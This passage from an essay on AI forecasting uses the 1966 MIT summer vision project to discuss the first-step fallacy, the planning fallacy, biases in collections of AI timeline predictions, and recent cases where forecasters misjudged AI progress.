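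Minsky came to a similar view through the MIT group's work on building with blocks. In *Easy Things Are Hard*, a section of his 1980s book *The Society of Mind*, he recalled that when the programs for seeing blocks worked badly, the group added programs that used touch sensors in the robot's fingers to check where things were. The robot also needed a way to avoid taking blocks from its tower to build it higher. Minsky concluded that many everyday problems were much more complicated than the puzzles and games adults think of as hard.

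He wrote this about twenty years after the summer project, so it is poor evidence of what he believed in 1966. Some researchers already knew that vision was hard. Shannon, the founder of information theory, said in 1961 that computers found pattern recognition "unusually difficult and cumbersome". Others were less interested in vision. Simon held that everything of interest in cognition takes longer than a tenth of a second, the time a person needs to recognise their mother.

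The memo gives this lesson some support. Papert allowed a few weeks for work on tools and cups, as someone might if they had never noticed how much processing it takes to see a cup. But he didn't compare vision with chess or logic, and he expected even a partial system to be a landmark. Only the legend supports the stronger claim that the group thought vision was easy enough to leave to an undergraduate.

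Moravec's paradox is also a poor guide to the order in which AI will gain abilities. Programs could recognise cups by the late 2010s, but no AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, until July 2025. A forecaster who assumed that the tasks hardest for people would be the easiest for AI would have expected the medal first.

### From bricks to cups

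Malik called his other explanation the fallacy of the successful first step. He said that in many vision problems, getting 50% of the solution takes a minute and getting 90% takes a day, but 99% may take five years and 99.99% may take longer than a lifetime. The figures are only illustrative, but they show how early progress can mislead. Someone who assumed that every further minute would halve the remaining errors, as the first did, would expect the program to be more than 99% right after seven minutes.

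The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic of AI, had called a similar mistake the "first-step fallacy", a term he took from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. He used it for the belief that AI research moves along a continuum that ends in true AI, so that any improvement in a program counts as progress towards it. His brother Stuart compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

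This is the lesson that the memo supports best. The plan sensibly started with a simple version of the program, but it mistakenly allowed only a few weeks to get from plain bricks to cups. The group's later success with blocks depended on straight edges and on corners that showed which faces belonged together, and a cup has few of either. The programs that eventually recognised cups learned from labelled photographs, so much of the work on blocks was not even a first step towards them.

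A false first step is much easier to identify in hindsight. Mitchell's examples of the fallacy include a description of GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, as a step towards general intelligence. A forum reply, *why ai is harder than we think*, argued that denying this was misguided, because the model could pick up a new task from a few examples. Later developments support the reply more than Mitchell's example, since OpenAI and its competitors built far more capable models by extending the same approach.

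Forecasters can usefully ask whether a method will keep working as the task gets harder. Papert could not have known whether the group's methods would work for the August goals, because he set those goals before the group had any results from July.

### How far plans usually overrun

Plans also run late for more ordinary reasons. The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own project will take, even when similar projects have overrun. Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross (1994) asked 37 students when they would finish their undergraduate theses. On average, the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5. Even when they assumed that everything would go as badly as possible, their average estimate was only 48.6 days. Fewer than a third finished by the date they had predicted.

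The students took about 1.6 times as long as they expected. Papert had 55 days from the date of the memo to the end of August, so a similar overrun would have taken the project into early October. The group took about three years to name simple blocks, roughly twenty times as long as planned. The field took about fifty years to recognise cups, more than three hundred times as long as planned. The planning fallacy might explain part of the delay with the blocks, but its effect is far too small to explain the delay with the cups.

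It is also unclear whether Papert committed the fallacy. The August goals may not have been his honest estimate, and in 1966 there were hardly any similar projects whose delays he could have ignored.

The distinction between grind and insight in Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012) explains the cups better. Grind takes mostly hard work and money, while insight takes new ideas. People can often estimate grind quite well if the project is not their own, but insight is much harder to predict. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers. They could say only that its age suggested a proof was probably not close.

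Minsky called vision difficult in an engineering sense rather than a theoretical one, treating it as a problem that enough routine work could solve. That was roughly right for plain blocks. But recognising cups took new ideas about how programs could learn from examples, as well as far more computing power and data, and nobody in July 1966 could have predicted when those ideas would come.

### Why the memo is not a forecast of human-level AI

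Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish timelines, which give a date by which something will happen, from plans, which are conditional predictions that carrying out certain steps will achieve a certain goal. Papert's memo is a plan, and its goal was a small part of what a human-level system would need. Someone could have expected a program to recognise cups by September and still thought that human-level AI was a century away.

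People who use the story as a warning can fairly reply that Papert's project had two advantages that forecasts of human-level AI usually lack. The researchers could get quick feedback and break the problem into parts, and experts tend to judge better under those conditions, according to Armstrong and Sotala. If capable researchers could be wrong by decades about when a computer would recognize a cup, they could easily be wrong by at least as much about human-level AI. This is a good reason to give such forecasts wide margins of error, but it doesn't show whether they are too early or too late.

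### What larger collections of forecasts show

Armstrong and Sotala started with 257 predictions about AI, going back to 1950, that researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected. They found 95 that gave a date for human-level AI, and Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range. The forecasts often differed by fifty years or more. About a third put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away.

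The paper became known for another finding, that experts' forecasts looked just like those of non-experts. This turned out to be a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that the column that supposedly identified the experts almost certainly recorded how each person had reached a prediction. Five people, including Moravec and Rodney Brooks, were therefore in both groups. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, accepted the correction and blamed a misunderstanding about how he had coded the data. Armstrong then compared the forecasters by field:

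| Forecasters | Human-level AI in 10 to 25 years | In more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The people working directly on general intelligence were clearly more optimistic than other AI researchers, though the groups are small. AI Impacts (2015), a project that studies AI forecasts, attributes part of this optimism to selection, since people who think AI will come soon are more likely to work on it. It estimates that this selection could make experts' forecasts decades too early.

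Surveys reduce a different bias, because they include people who would never have published a prediction. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported on a survey of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near AI. In 1972, 27% of those who answered the question expected human-level systems within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. (The figures add up to 101% because of rounding.)

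Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, noted that the median answer in Michie's survey, fifty years, was further away than in almost all later surveys. The six public forecasts from before 1980 in AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* were much more optimistic, all giving less than thirty years. Michie's survey had about ten times as many respondents as there were forecasts, so it is probably a better guide to ordinary opinion in the field.

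Michie's survey has weaknesses too. Respondents apparently could not choose anything between 20 and 50 years, so someone who expected human-level AI in 35 years may have picked 50. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* says that Michie gave little information about the method, and it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself. The survey also took place six years after the summer project, when some of the early hopes had already failed, so the same people might have answered differently in 1966.

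Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, went back to the original sources of many predictions and concluded that early AI forecasts really were over-optimistic, and that this optimism peaked between 1956 and 1973. In 1957 Simon expected a computer to be world chess champion within ten years. In 1967, a year after the summer project, Minsky wrote in a book under his own name that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. That statement is much better evidence of his optimism than the legend about the project.

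But Muehlhauser also found that some famous quotations make people seem more optimistic than they were. Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do" within twenty years. In the same passage, he expected people to keep an advantage in jobs that involved rough surroundings or face-to-face contact, so he probably did not mean human-level AI.

A 1970 *Life* magazine article quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. The article was careless in other ways, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". The legend of the summer project also credits Minsky with a larger promise and a shorter deadline than his own writing supports.

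Some of the optimism may have been salesmanship. Patrick Winston, whose program had named the group's blocks, told *Fortune* in 1982 that when money for AI was scarce, researchers had been "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". Papert had less reason to exaggerate in the memo because he was writing for the people who would do the work.

### A case remembered for its failure

A forecaster who wants to use past forecasts to judge today's needs a reference class, a set of similar cases that shows how often such forecasts go wrong. The summer project can't provide that rate by itself. People remember it because they find the contrast between one summer and fifty years funny, and they rarely retell stories of research plans that finished on time.

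Cautious researchers are also easy to miss. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications did not indicate how soon their authors expected human-level AI, and suggested that sceptics may have had less motivation to write about it.

The same problem can distort conclusions drawn from a much larger collection of forecasts. Armstrong and Sotala compared 15 failed predictions with the rest of their database, found the two groups similar, and inferred that recent forecasts probably suffered from the same errors. AI Impacts objected that failed predictions are not a fair sample of past predictions, because those with short deadlines fail first.

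A list of failed forecasts makes past forecasters seem to have expected AI sooner than they did, because short-term forecasts can fail sooner. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000 equal numbers of people predict human-level AI in ten, twenty and thirty years, and that it still doesn't exist at the end of 2010. By then every forecast from 1980 has failed, as have the ten- and twenty-year forecasts from 1990 and the ten-year forecasts from 2000. Half of the failed forecasts were for ten years, although only a third of all the forecasts were. Papert's August deadline is an extreme example of a short-term forecast, since the group could miss it within two months.

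### Forecasts that were too slow

The xkcd comic that repeats the legend is also a good example of the opposite error, overestimating how long a task will take. In *Tasks*, published in September 2014, a programmer can check in a few hours whether a user took a photo in a national park, but needs a research team and five years to check whether the photo shows a bird. In October the photo-sharing site Flickr launched Park or Bird, a web page that did both.

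Flickr's engineers used a deep neural network, a method already many years in development. The comic was therefore right that the problem needed years of research, but most of that research had already happened. Flickr also had an easier job than the makers of a self-driving car, because nobody gets hurt if a web page mistakes a kite for a bird. Malik similarly said that people tolerate a few wrong pictures in image search.

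Professional forecasters have also underestimated the speed of AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked two groups when an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting contests, gave it a 2.3% chance of happening by the end of 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the standard by solving five of the six problems.

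This is stronger evidence than the Flickr story because the institute chose the question before anyone knew the answer, but it is still a single striking case. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* covers a whole set of questions and reports no overall bias. The forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks, the standard tests for AI systems, but overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of publications. *2025 in AI predictions* found that predictions about 2025 had mostly overestimated AI's progress, although people who publish bold short-term predictions are more likely to expect fast progress.

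Those who expect slower progress can reply that a test score is only another first step. Mitchell argued that benchmarks with names like "reading comprehension" measure a very limited version of the skill, and that programs can sometimes score well by using shortcuts. That objection is reasonable for many benchmarks but less convincing for the olympiad, where the problems are new each year and a system has to write out full proofs.

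Driving is a better example for the sceptics. Mitchell cites a 2016 prediction in *Business Insider* of 10 million self-driving cars on the road by 2020, which was far too optimistic. A forecaster who took the legend as a reason to add several years to every AI prediction would have improved that one but made the olympiad forecasts even worse.
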